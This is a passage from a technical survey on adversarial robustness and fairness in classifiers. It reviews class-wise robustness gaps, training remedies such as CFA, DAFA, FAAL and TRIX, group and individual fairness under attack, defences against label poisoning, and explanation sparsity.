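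Errors under attack include ordinary mistakes, which the model makes even without an attack, and correct answers that the attack flips. The rate of ordinary mistakes is 34.8% for cats and 6.1% for cars, and the rate of flipped answers is 47.9% for cats and 28.2% for cars. Ordinary mistakes therefore account for about 29 of the 48 percentage points between the two classes' total error rates under attack.

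Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, also found cats much more vulnerable than other classes. They point out that normally trained models already treat classes unequally and that adversarial training tends to widen the difference. The paper's 2020 preprint reports the same pattern across datasets, network designs and training schedules.

Xu and colleagues explain the gap with a two-class Gaussian model, similar to Tran and colleagues', in which adversarial training moves the boundary towards the more spread-out class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *DAFA*, that a class is hard to protect when it resembles other classes. Cats had the lowest accuracy under attack when they trained a model on cats and four other kinds of animal, but the highest when they combined the same cat images with four non-animal classes. Across the ten CIFAR-10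 classes, accuracy under attack rose with a class's average distance from the others but showed no clear relation to the variety of images within it, which counts against spread as the main cause.

### Larger perturbations in training

Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022), varied the ε used in training from 4/255 to 16/255. They attacked the models at 16/255 with a one-step attack, which is weaker than PGD. As the training ε increased, a ResNet-50's average accuracy under attack rose from 28.9% to 41.3%. Accuracy on ships rose from 34% to 62%, but accuracy on cats fell from 12% to 8% and on deer from 18% to 14%. The standard deviation of accuracy across classes grew from 11 to 20 percentage points.

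Under PGD the standard deviation also grew, from about 3 points to 12. But the average accuracy rose from 3% to 24%, and at 3% there was little room for classes to differ. Relative to the average, the classes became more equal. The best evidence that large perturbations harm hard classes is therefore the falling accuracy on cats and deer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, found a similar decline when testing with PGD at the more usual size of 8/255. Raising the training ε above 8/255 helped the easy classes and harmed the hard ones around the epochs (passes through the training data) with the best average accuracy.

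To make robustness more equal across classes, Ma and colleagues added to the average loss a penalty proportional to the variance of the classes' losses under attack. The effect was small. For a ResNet-18 trained and attacked with PGD at 16/255, the standard deviation of accuracy across classes fell from 11.3 to 10.3 points, with no loss of average accuracy.

### Different training for each class

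The simplest remedy is to give more weight to the losses of classes with below-average accuracy. Benz and colleagues' preprint and *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers* both report that this makes classes more equal but lowers overall accuracy or robustness. Xu and colleagues' method, FRL, instead sets a fairness allowance, τ, which limits how many percentage points any class's error may exceed the average by. If a class exceeds this limit, FRL raises that class's loss weight and trains it against larger perturbations.

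Most later methods modify TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + η) )

The first term is the loss on the unaltered image. The second term, weighted by β, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise predictions that change under attack.

#### Smaller perturbations for hard classes

Wei and colleagues' CFA sets a separate ε and β for each class. After each epoch, it computes the share t of the class's training images that the model classifies correctly under attack, then sets

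class ε = (λ + t) · ε

With ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.5, a class with t = 30% is trained at 6.4/255 and a class with t = 80% at 10.4/255. A similar rule lowers β for hard classes, which gives more weight to unaltered images in their training.

CFA also addresses the instability of worst-class accuracy during training. In ordinary adversarial training, this accuracy can change by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs while the average barely changes. In one run, epoch 108 had the highest average accuracy under attack, 53.2%, but only 23.5% on the worst class. At epoch 110, the average was 52.6% and worst-class accuracy was 28.1%. CFA averages the model's parameters over epochs and skips any epoch in which worst-class accuracy on held-out images is below 20%.

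Ordinary parameter averaging, which doesn't treat classes differently, produced about half of CFA's gain in worst-class accuracy over TRADES. Worst-class accuracy was 21.7% with TRADES alone, 24.2% with TRADES and averaging, and 26.5% with TRADES and CFA. A designer can start by averaging parameters and checking worst-class accuracy before choosing an epoch, since both steps take little extra work.

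#### Weights based on similarity

DAFA, Lee and colleagues' method, shifts weight to a hard class from the classes it resembles. Let pᵢ(j) be the average probability that the model assigns to class j on images of class i. Class i is harder than class j if pᵢ(i) is lower than pⱼ(j). Each class starts with a weight of 1. For every pair in which i is the harder class, DAFA adds λ · pᵢ(j) · pⱼ(j) to the weight of i and subtracts the same amount from the weight of j. The following invented example has three classes and λ = 1.

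| Images of | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of truck | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Dogs | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Trucks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Trucks are the easiest class, but the weight for dogs falls more because the model confuses cats with dogs more often than with trucks. Each class's weight multiplies both its loss on unaltered images and its ε. If the usual ε is 8/255, the model trains on cat images with an ε of about 11/255 and on dog images with an ε of about 6/255.

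DAFA and FRL thus enlarge perturbations for hard classes, while CFA shrinks them. The methods may differ partly because the researchers measured accuracy at different points in training. Wei and colleagues found that larger perturbations harmed hard classes near the best epochs but helped them in the last epochs by reducing overfitting, and Lee and colleagues report accuracy from the last five epochs. DAFA also improves less from changing perturbation sizes than from weighting the loss. In Lee and colleagues' tests, worst-class accuracy rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with class-specific perturbations alone, to 28.1% with loss weights alone, and to 30.5% with both.

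#### The worst mixture of classes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, use distributionally robust optimisation to choose the weights. Their method, FAAL, solves

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_c · (average loss of class c under attack)

The weights q add up to 1, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights can be at most δ. Without that limit, the maximization would put all the weight on the worst class. With ten classes and δ = 0.5, the value FAAL uses for CIFAR-10, a single class can still receive about half the weight. FAAL takes the following steps for each batch.

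1. Perturb the images, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. For each class, compute the average margin by which the most probable wrong class beats the right one.
3. Find the allowed weights that make the weighted sum of these margins largest.
4. Update the model on the weighted loss.

FAAL can quickly improve an existing model's worst-class robustness. Zhang and colleagues used it to fine-tune a large adversarially trained network for two epochs. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, worst-class accuracy rose from 24.4% to 35.7%, while average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.8%. FRL took 80 epochs to reach 33.1%, and average accuracy fell to 47.0%. When they also perturbed the model's parameters during the two epochs of FAAL, worst-class accuracy reached 36.9% with no loss of average robustness.

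On smaller networks trained from scratch, TRADES reached an average accuracy of 49.1% and a worst-class accuracy of 20.7%, compared with 48.5% and 33.6% for the version of FAAL based on TRADES. FAAL's runs included parameter averaging, which may explain a few points of the worst-class gain.

#### Different attacks for easy and hard classes

*TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) varies the kind of attack by class. An untargeted attack pushes an image towards any wrong answer, while a targeted attack pushes it towards one chosen wrong class and usually succeeds less often. TRIX computes class weights with DAFA's formula, then trains classes with above-average weights on untargeted attacks and the others on targeted attacks towards randomly chosen classes.

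Most of the benefit seems to come from the weights. In a test with PGD, mixing the attacks without class-specific weights or perturbation sizes raised worst-class accuracy from 26.8% to 28.2%. DAFA reached 36.5% and the full TRIX method reached 38.9%, although TRIX's average accuracy was about one point lower than DAFA's.

### What the remedies cost

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because even the baselines differ. Ordinary PGD training reached a worst-class accuracy of 20.1% in Wei's experiments but 12.9% in Zhang's. Medi and colleagues tested several methods, all based on TRADES, in the same setting, using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and an adaptive version of AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They also included BAT, which adjusts attack strength for each class; WAT, which adjusts class weights using results on held-out data; and FAIR-TAT, which targets the classes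 that the model tends to confuse.

| Method | Average accuracy under attack | Worst-class accuracy under attack | Change in average from TRADES (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.7% | 23.1% | – |
| FRL | 45.3% | 26.7% | −4.4 |
| BAT | 46.0% | 18.5% | −3.7 |
| WAT | 46.2% | 28.8% | −3.6 |
| CFA | 50.8% | 26.9% | +1.1 |
| FAIR-TAT | 50.3% | 28.1% | +0.6 |
| DAFA | 49.5% | 30.2% | −0.3 |
| TRIX | 49.1% | 32.7% | −0.7 |

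DAFA and TRIX raised worst-class accuracy by 7 and 10 points and lost less than one point of average robustness. CFA lost none, probably because it averages parameters. FRL and WAT lost much more average robustness and had smaller gains in worst-class accuracy, and BAT made the worst class less robust. Lee and colleagues ran a separate comparison without FAIR-TAT or TRIX and found the same order of worst-class accuracy among the other methods. FAAL is missing from both comparisons, so its higher figures do not show that it beats TRIX.

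The easy classes can get worse even when the average doesn't change. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), which also trains against the worst distribution of classes, reports large gains for cats and deer but slight losses for some of the strongest classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes a method that penalises the size of the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class. This method also improved worst-class accuracy.

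None of these methods makes the worst class safe. Even with TRIX, attacks succeed on about two thirds of that class's images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 100 test images each, TRIX raised worst-class accuracy from 1.5% to 2.9%, a gain of one or two images.

### Scoring robustness class by class

The remedies above act during training. To audit a finished model without attacking it, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, divide an earlier measure, the GREAT Score, by class. For an image x with true class y, the score is

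g(x) = √(π/2) · max( 0, p_y(x) − highest p_j(x) among the other classes )

where p is the model's confidence in a class, between 0 and 1. If the model gives the right class 0.7 and its nearest rival 0.2, then g is about 0.63. Shah and colleagues treat g as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 change, the straight-line length of the perturbation, needed to alter the prediction. They average g within each class, then report the lowest class score and the difference between the highest and lowest. They also report a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average.

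One evaluation covered 17 published CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness in different ways. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Models with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between classes but lower Gini coefficients, so whether robustness appears to increase inequality depends on the measure.

A small gap can again mean that every class scores poorly. The model with the smallest gap, listed as Wu2020, had class scores from 0.05 to 0.16. The model with the largest gap, Augustin2020, had scores from 0.22 to 0.65, so its weakest class scored higher than Wu2020's strongest. But under real attacks, the two models had almost the same average accuracy, at 73.7% and 72.9%. Much of the difference in their scores must therefore come from differences in the models' confidence.

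Even if g were a valid bound, the certificate would cover only ℓ2 changes, while the training methods above defend against ℓ∞ changes. A class score is also an average, so it does not give the share of images that are safe at a particular ε. A score of 0.2 could mean that half the images have a bound of 0.4 and the other half have a bound of 0. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues' formula allows a sampling error of 0.07 in each class score and 0.14 in the gap, which is more than Wu2020's entire gap of 0.11.

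A more basic problem with the bound is that g depends on the temperature T by which Shah and colleagues scale a model's outputs before turning them into confidences. An image's distance from the decision boundary does not depend on T, because changing T does not change which class the model ranks first. With the softmax function that they use for ImageNet, lowering T towards zero brings g close to 1.25 for every correctly classified image, however near the boundary it lies. Lowering T from 1 to 0.10 raised one ImageNet model's average score from 0.545 to 0.800 without altering the model. A valid bound would need a limit on how quickly confidence can change as the image changes.

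GF-Score is still useful for quick screening. It needs only the model's ordinary outputs, and it identifies cats as a weak class, as attacks do. Two ImageNet models scored 0.000 on their worst class, which means that for nearly every image in that class, the model was either wrong without any attack or right by a negligible margin. Auditors should still test weak classes with a strong attack before relying on the scores.

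### From output classes to people

Differences in robustness between classes can matter a great deal for safety. Benz and colleagues point out that an attacker can concentrate on a vulnerable class, such as "human" in a self-driving car's vision system. But equal robustness for "cat" and "truck" doesn't by itself show whether a model is fair to protected groups. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their "robust fairness" may differ from the traditional meaning of fairness in machine learning.

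Suppose that under attack the lender's model correctly classifies 80% of repayers, 70% of male defaulters and 30% of female defaulters. If half the defaulters are women, the model correctly classifies 50% of defaulters overall, so the class-wise gap is 30 points. Retraining then raises accuracy to 90% for male defaulters and 40% for female defaulters, and leaves it unchanged for repayers. The class-wise gap falls to 15 points, but the gap between male and female defaulters grows from 40 points to 50.

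This lender may not need equal robustness between classes. Dishonest brokers want approvals, so the lender mainly has to recognise defaulters under attack. Giving up some of that protection to help the "repays" class would narrow the robustness gap in some models but make fraud easier.

Class-wise methods directly address group fairness only when the classes are the groups, as in Tran's ethnicity classifiers. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face identification system might protect ethnic communities unequally, but their class-level results on CIFAR-10 cannot show whether it does. Each output class in face identification is normally one person, so a tester would have to group those people by ethnicity and compare the groups' accuracy under attack.

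A model can be equally accurate across classes on unaltered data and still be less robust for some of them. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an example of three classes with similar accuracy, one of which lies much closer to the decision boundary. The same can happen with groups of people. The relevant test for the lender is accuracy under attack for each combination of group and true outcome.

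## Training for fairness between protected groups under attack

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues illustrate unequal vulnerability between groups with a classifier that gets every unaltered case right. An attacker who can change each input by up to a fixed amount can flip 70% of the classifier's answers in one subgroup and 30% in the other. A different decision boundary for the same data is just as accurate, but the attacker can flip 30% of the answers in each subgroup.

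To look for such differences in real models, they calculate, for any distance r,

share safe at r = (members classified correctly and further than r from the boundary) / (all members of the group)

At r = 0 this share is ordinary accuracy. It falls as r grows, and falls faster for a vulnerable group. For deep networks, Nanda and colleagues used two substitutes for the exact distance to the boundary. A successful attack shows that the boundary is no further away than the altered image. Randomised smoothing averages the model's predictions over noisy copies of an image and gives a distance within which the averaged prediction very probably stays the same. They checked both on logistic regression, where the exact distance is known, using 151 groups defined by class, race or sex. For 125 of these groups, the attacks correctly indicated whether the group was more or less robust than everyone else.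 Smoothing did so for 101, which is not much better than guessing.

They then trained several networks to predict age from the UTKFace photographs. In all of them, predictions tended to be easier to change for Black people and harder for Asian people, although the size of the difference varied. This comparison did not hold age constant, and predictions for people aged 40 to 60 were also easier to change, so some of the racial difference may come from age. Penalizing the difference between groups reduced it.

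Adversarial training can make group fairness worse. According to Rivas and Frank, Sooksatra and Rivas found in 2021 that it widened the gap in robustness between classes and, on census income data, also increased a measure of unfairness based on equalised odds. In *Keynote*, a talk abstract, Rivas says that adversarial training harms several fairness measures.

### A fairness allowance inside adversarial training

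Rivas and Frank's own experiments put a limit on group unfairness inside adversarial training. Their models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using 45,222 records from the Adult dataset. A predicted high income is the positive prediction, like an approved loan. The models do not receive a person's sex, which the training procedure uses only to compute the gap between men and women. The problem is

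minimise over θ: average loss on attacked records

subject to: ( average p for men − average p for women )² ≤ τ

where p is the predicted probability of a high income for an attacked record. The unit of τ is therefore a squared difference in average probability. An allowance of 0.015 permits a difference of √0.015, or about 12 percentage points.

The constraint applies to probabilities, but the demographic parity gap depends on the model's decisions, so a designer has to measure the gap separately. If p were 0.51 for every man and 0.49 for every woman, the average difference would be only 2 points, but the model would predict a high income for all the men and none of the women. If p were 0.45 for every man and 0.35 for every woman, the difference would be 10 points, but the parity gap would be zero.

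To enforce the limit, let g be the squared difference minus τ. Training minimises

loss + λ · g + (μ/2) · max(0, g)²

An ordinary fairness penalty keeps λ fixed. Here λ and μ start at 0 and 1 and rise while the model breaks the limit.

1. Take a batch of 32 records and perturb them to raise the current model's loss.
2. Compute the loss and g on the perturbed records, and update the model. If the batch contains only one sex, use the loss alone.
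3. After each pass through the data, perturb the whole training set again and compute g on it.
4. Add g to λ, and set λ to 0 if the result is negative.
5. Double μ if the model still breaks the limit and g is more than a quarter of the previous violation.
6. After at most 40 passes, keep the version with the lowest loss under attack among those that met the limit on held-out data.

Suppose τ is 0.015 and the average difference after the first pass is 18 points. Then g is 0.0324 − 0.015 = 0.0174, and λ rises to 0.0174. If the difference after the second pass is 17 points, g is 0.0139, λ rises to 0.0313 and μ doubles to 2. Because g is so small, λ grows slowly, and when the difference barely shrinks between passes, the penalty increases mainly because μ doubles.

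The attacker can change six numerical fields by up to ε standard deviations each: age, years of education, weekly working hours, capital gains, capital losses and a survey weight. At ε = 0.3, the limit is roughly four years for age and three and a half hours for weekly working hours. Occupation and the other categorical fields stay fixed. Some attacked records are implausible because the years of education can change while the education category does not.

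The table shows results under attack at ε = 0.3, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high earners and low earners. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Standard | 64.1% | 23.9 | +14.0 |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial | 71.9% | 19.2 | +16.1 |
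| Logistic regression | Adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Small neural network | Standard | 62.8% | 24.2 | +6.4 |
| Small neural network | Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 | +9.9 |
| Small neural network | Adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

On unaltered data, the network's parity gap was 18.6 points after standard training, and the attack widened it to 24.2. Adversarial training prevented nearly all of this widening but left the original gap in place. The fairness allowance then cut the gap from 18.9 points to 9.6 and lowered balanced accuracy by 3.1 points. The resulting network was still 8.3 points more accurate than the standard one under attack, but 4 points less accurate on unaltered data.

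The group rates also show an effect like the one Sooksatra and Rivas reported. For logistic regression on unaltered data, adversarial training without an allowance lowered the share of high-earning men the model found from 62% to 58%, and the share of high-earning women from 49% to 40%. This widened the equal opportunity gap by 5 points, while the parity gap barely moved. In the network, the equal opportunity gap hardly changed.

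The attack was more effective for men, flipping 24% of the standard network's correct answers, compared with 9% for women. After adversarial training, it flipped 4% for men and 2% for women.

### The disadvantage changes sides

Under attack, the network correctly identified high-earning women 9.9 percentage points less often than high-earning men before the allowance, and 9.8 points more often after it. The next table gives the underlying rates. The false positive rates were calculated from the other published figures.

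| Under attack at ε = 0.3 | Men, no allowance | Men, τ = 0.015 | Women, no allowance | Women, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted high income | 27.6% | 20.5% | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| True positive rate | 59.3% | 47.6% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| False positive rate | 13.1% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

A parity target cannot prevent such a reversal, because it constrains only each group's rate of positive predictions, b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR, where b is again the share of the group that is truly positive. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay. If a lender approves all the applicants in group A who would repay, all those in group B who would not, and no one else, it approves 50% of each group. The parity gap is then zero, but the equal opportunity gap is 100 points in favour of A. Swapping the groups reverses the gap. Any smaller gap t is also possible. If one group has a true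 positive rate of t and a false positive rate of 0, and the other has a true positive rate of 0 and a false positive rate of t, both have a positive rate of t/2. Perfect parity is therefore compatible with an equal opportunity gap of any size, in either direction.

In the census data, a tight parity target also makes a reversal likely. Rivas and Frank split the parity gap into three parts, with M for men and W for women:

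parity gap = b_M (TPR_M − TPR_W) + (1 − b_M)(FPR_M − FPR_W) + (b_M − b_W)(TPR_W − FPR_W)

Their group rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. For the network under attack, the parts are as follows, in points and subject to rounding.

| Source of the parity gap | No allowance | τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Different true positive rates | 3.1 | −3.1 |
| Different false positive rates | 6.6 | 2.2 |
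| Different shares of high earners | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| Total | 18.9 | 9.6 |

The part that comes from the different shares of high earners is positive for any model that can tell high earners from low earners among women. With the allowance it is 10.4 points, which is more than the entire remaining gap. A network that kept the same rates for women and satisfied equalised odds would therefore have a parity gap of about 10 points. To get below that, training has to give women a higher true positive rate than men, or a higher false positive rate. Tightening the allowance had the expected effect on the network:

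| τ (squared difference in average probability) | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 18.9 | +9.9 |
| 0.025 | 73.1% | 14.8 | +1.8 |
| 0.020 | 72.1% | 12.2 | −3.3 |
| 0.015 | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |
| 0.010 | 69.9% | 7.3 | −14.3 |
| 0.005 | 67.0% | 2.9 | −22.5 |

The average equal opportunity gap crosses zero between 0.025 and 0.020, but the runs varied so much (standard deviation about 5 points) that three are too few to locate the crossing. At 0.015, all three networks favoured women, while one of the three logistic regressions still favoured men. A designer who cares about both criteria would also have to limit the difference in true positive rates and accept a larger parity gap.

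Most of the improvement in parity came from levelling down. The network's parity gap fell by 9.3 points, 7.1 from fewer positive predictions for men and 2.2 from more positive predictions for women. Some of the positive predictions removed for men had been wrong, but the network also identified 12 fewer of every 100 high-earning men, and only 8 more of every 100 high-earning women. Because high-earning men outnumber high-earning women by more than five to one in these data, the network missed about eight more high-earning men for each additional high-earning woman it identified.

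### How far the evidence goes

These results come from three runs on one dataset with two recorded sexes. The training attack was also weak. It took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so no field could move by more than 0.10, although the nominal limit was 0.3. The test attack was stronger, with ten steps of 0.06 from a random starting point. Against logistic regression, no attack on accuracy within these limits could be stronger, because the direction that raises the loss never changes. Against the network, an attack with more starting points or more steps might cause more errors.

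Rivas and Frank did not train a standard model under the same fairness limit, or an adversarially trained one with a fixed fairness penalty. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the adjustable λ and μ worked better than a fixed penalty, or whether adversarial training changes how much accuracy is lost to reach parity. They did test the shortcut of training on a fixed set of perturbed records made by attacking a standard model, but at ε = 0.3 the network's balanced accuracy was only 4%, compared with 74% when they generated new attacks for each batch.

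Their attack was also designed to cause errors, but a different attacker might try to cause unfairness. Suppose a lender approves 90 of the 100 good applicants in each of two groups. An attack that turns ten approvals into refusals in each group lowers accuracy but leaves the equal opportunity gap at zero. If it instead causes 20 refusals in one group and none in the other, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the gap grows to 20 points. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) reports that small perturbations can change group gaps considerably, and that training for fairness alone does not necessarily protect against this. It proves a link between the robustness of fairness and the robustness of accuracy, and combines fair classification with adversarial training to improve both.

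*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that fairness training that gives an underrepresented group more influence can make that group easier to attack. The Gaussian proof by Tran and colleagues does not cover this case.

### Individual fairness as a kind of robustness

An auditor can test for individual fairness, the similar treatment of similar people, by altering the names on job applications and checking whether the model's answers change. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turn this kind of audit into a training method called SenSR. The training procedure searches for altered people on whom the model does badly, much as adversarial training does, but it measures the size of an alteration differently. In essence, the problem is

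min over θ of max over Q with W(Q, P) ≤ δ of E_Q[ loss ]

where P is the training data and W a Wasserstein distance. The cost of turning a person with features x into one with features x′ is

(x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′)

The matrix Σ removes a chosen set of sensitive directions before the difference between two inputs is measured, so movement along those directions adds nothing to the distance. Examples with different labels are infinitely far apart. Unlike in Ehyaei and colleagues' Wasserstein ball, a change of group adds no distance, because the model is supposed to give the same answer after it.

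For the census data, Yurochkin and colleagues chose three sensitive directions: recorded sex, recorded race, and the combination of other features that best predicts sex in a logistic regression. If men in the data work longer hours and more often have certain jobs, the search can change hours and jobs together along the third direction without penalty.

1. For each person in a batch, find the features x′ that make the loss minus λ times the cost as large as possible.
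2. Raise λ if the average cost exceeded the budget δ, and lower it if the cost was below the budget.
3. Update the model on the altered people, with their original labels.

They tested the result by copying each record and changing only whether it said "husband" or "wife", and then by making four copies of each record, one for each combination of sex and race. The last column of the table shows how much the model's ability to recognise each income class differs between men and women.

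| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same answer for husband and wife | Same answer for all four copies | Gap between the sexes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 17.9 |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 14.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 8.2 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 6.8 |

SenSR did best on the husband and wife test, even though those words were not among its sensitive directions. It had the smallest group gap but lost 4 points of balanced accuracy. Adversarial debiasing, which aims for group fairness, more than halved the group gap but made individual treatment less consistent than standard training did.

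The protection again depends on the choice of distance. If a lender lists only recorded sex as sensitive, the model can go on penalising part-time work. If the lender adds the direction that separates men from women, the model has to ignore part of the information in working hours, even if hours help to predict repayment. More data does not settle this choice. Yurochkin and colleagues bound the error in their estimate of the worst-case loss, and one term of the bound is

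L · κ · R² / √δ

where L is how steeply the loss can change with distance, R the width of the feature space and κ the error in the chosen cost as a share of R². The terms for sampling error shrink as the training set grows, but this one stays the same unless the distance itself improves.

A second experiment shows the same dependence. A network that rated words as positive or negative gave typically white American names much better scores than typically African American ones, with an average difference of 7.0 on its internal scale. SenSR reduced the difference to 0.3 when it learned its sensitive directions from a general list of baby names, and to 0.1 when it learned them from the names in the test. Yurochkin and colleagues then compared the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food". The standard network's scores differed by 4.1. The difference was 0.2 with the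 general list but 1.1 with the test names, so tailoring the distance to the name test made it less useful for this comparison.

### Certified versions

SenSR searches with gradients, so it can miss the worst case. It comes with a statistical certificate that compares the worst-case loss in the ball with the ordinary loss, but the certificate concerns the average over many people, so one applicant could still be treated very differently from a near-identical one.

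Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, certify an upper limit on how far apart a model's outputs can be for any two people within a given distance of each other, including people who appear in no dataset. They enclose each curved function in the network between straight segments and compute the limit with a mixed-integer solver, which handles yes-or-no choices as well as continuous values. The limit gets tighter the longer the solver runs.

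The certificates gave further evidence that leaving out sensitive features is not enough. In each network that Benussi and colleagues trained without these features, two people a distance of 0.25 apart could receive probabilities that differed by more than 0.5, which puts them on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off. They then trained networks using the solver in place of the gradient search. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified difference was on average about 28,000 times smaller than with SenSR, though a few values near zero could dominate such an average. Balanced accuracy rose slightly. Each network took about three hours to train and had at most two hidden layers of 64 units.

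In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) divide the work between a data producer and whoever builds the classifier. The producer converts each record into a new set of numbers so that everyone similar to a given person ends up within ε of that person. The builder, who trains the classifier on these numbers, can then certify fairness for that person by proving ordinary robustness at ε. Benussi and colleagues object that this covers only a finite set of people, so the classifier could still be unfair to others.

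Guaranteeing fairness for everyone has a drawback, because it also constrains the model for people who could not exist. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. The paper instead certifies fairness over populations close to the real one, as in SenSR, and its bounds can also serve as a training objective for larger networks.

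Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, use a narrower definition, under which two people who differ only in sensitive attributes must get the same prediction. They start from a network that provably meets this condition, such as one with tiny random weights that a verifier has checked. Each update then preserves the condition with the help of randomised response, a survey technique that protects respondents by randomly changing their answers with a known probability. They report accurate models and much faster training than when a verifier runs during training. In an earlier study they cite, a verifier proved 19 of 25 existing classifiers unfair by this definition and reached no verdict on the other six.

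But a designer can meet the narrower definition by deleting the sensitive attributes from the model's inputs. Rivas and Frank's models did not take sex as an input, so they automatically met this definition for sex, yet the adversarially trained network still had a parity gap of 18.9 points. A lender should therefore check which distance a certificate of individual fairness uses, and whether that distance accounts for features that act as proxies for the protected attribute.

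### Corrupted training data

An attacker may be able to alter the training data instead of the inputs. A broker who supplies past loan records could mark some good borrowers in one group as defaulters. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows with ten loan applicants that fair training can magnify the damage. Flipping the labels of two men lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 100% to 90%, but it lowers the accuracy of a classifier with equal approval rates from 80% to 60%. In larger datasets, group size probably contributes to this effect, because many fairness methods give both groups equal weight even though a hundred false records are 1% of a group of 10,000 and 10% of a group of 1,000.

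FR-Train trains a classifier against two other networks. One predicts a person's group from the classifier's prediction, as in adversarial debiasing. The other learns to distinguish training records paired with the classifier's predictions from records in a small, trusted dataset paired with their true labels. The classifier is trained to make both tasks hard. If corrupted labels have skewed the classifier, its predictions will not fit the trusted data, and the second network can detect the mismatch. FR-Train also uses the second network's output to give suspicious training records less weight.

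In tests on the Adult data, Roh and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, all in one group and chosen to reduce accuracy the most. The parity ratio in the table is the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means the rates are equal.

| Method | Ratio and accuracy, clean data | Ratio and accuracy, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33, 84.7% | 0.19, 81.9% |
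| Fairness penalty | 0.83, 82.6% | 0.74, 80.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.85, 76.7% | 0.76, 56.3% |
| FR-Train | 0.83, 82.4% | 0.85, 80.9% |

FR-Train kept its parity ratio and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. Its advantage was smaller on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. There, a simpler method that reweights training examples was 67.1% accurate with or without the corruption, while FR-Train averaged 65.3% over ten runs on the corrupted data.

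Obtaining the trusted dataset is the difficult part. In these tests it was 5% the size of the training data, and paid online workers labeled it by guessing each person's income or whether they would reoffend. With up to 11 answers per question, the workers were about as accurate as a logistic regression, which was right 66% of the time on COMPAS and 80% on Adult. FR-Train did nearly as well with these labels as with the true ones. On synthetic data, a trusted set of 0.1% was too small and harmed training until Roh and colleagues gave the second network less influence. A lender would have to build its trusted set from loans whose outcomes it has checked in its own accounts, with enough borrowers from each group, because it could not rely on strangers' guesses about who will repay.

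## Keeping explanations usable

Even if a lender's model resists attack and treats groups fairly, the lender still has to tell applicants why it refused them. With a neural network, this usually means computing a post hoc explanation. The training methods above change the model, so they also change what the explanation has to describe.

### Whether robust training makes a model easier to explain

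Many post hoc methods start from the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's score changes as each feature changes. For an image, the size of the gradient at each pixel forms a saliency map. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from baseline to input.

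Saliency maps of ordinary networks tend to look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks more often follow the object in the picture. In their 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues reported signs that people find robust networks easier to understand, but treated this as unconfirmed. Later work has mostly measured sparsity, which is how concentrated an explanation is on a few features. It is usually measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all features have equal weight and close to 1 if one feature has nearly all of it.

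Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training raised the average Gini coefficient of the gradient from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the coefficient rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, but the training attack there was much weaker.

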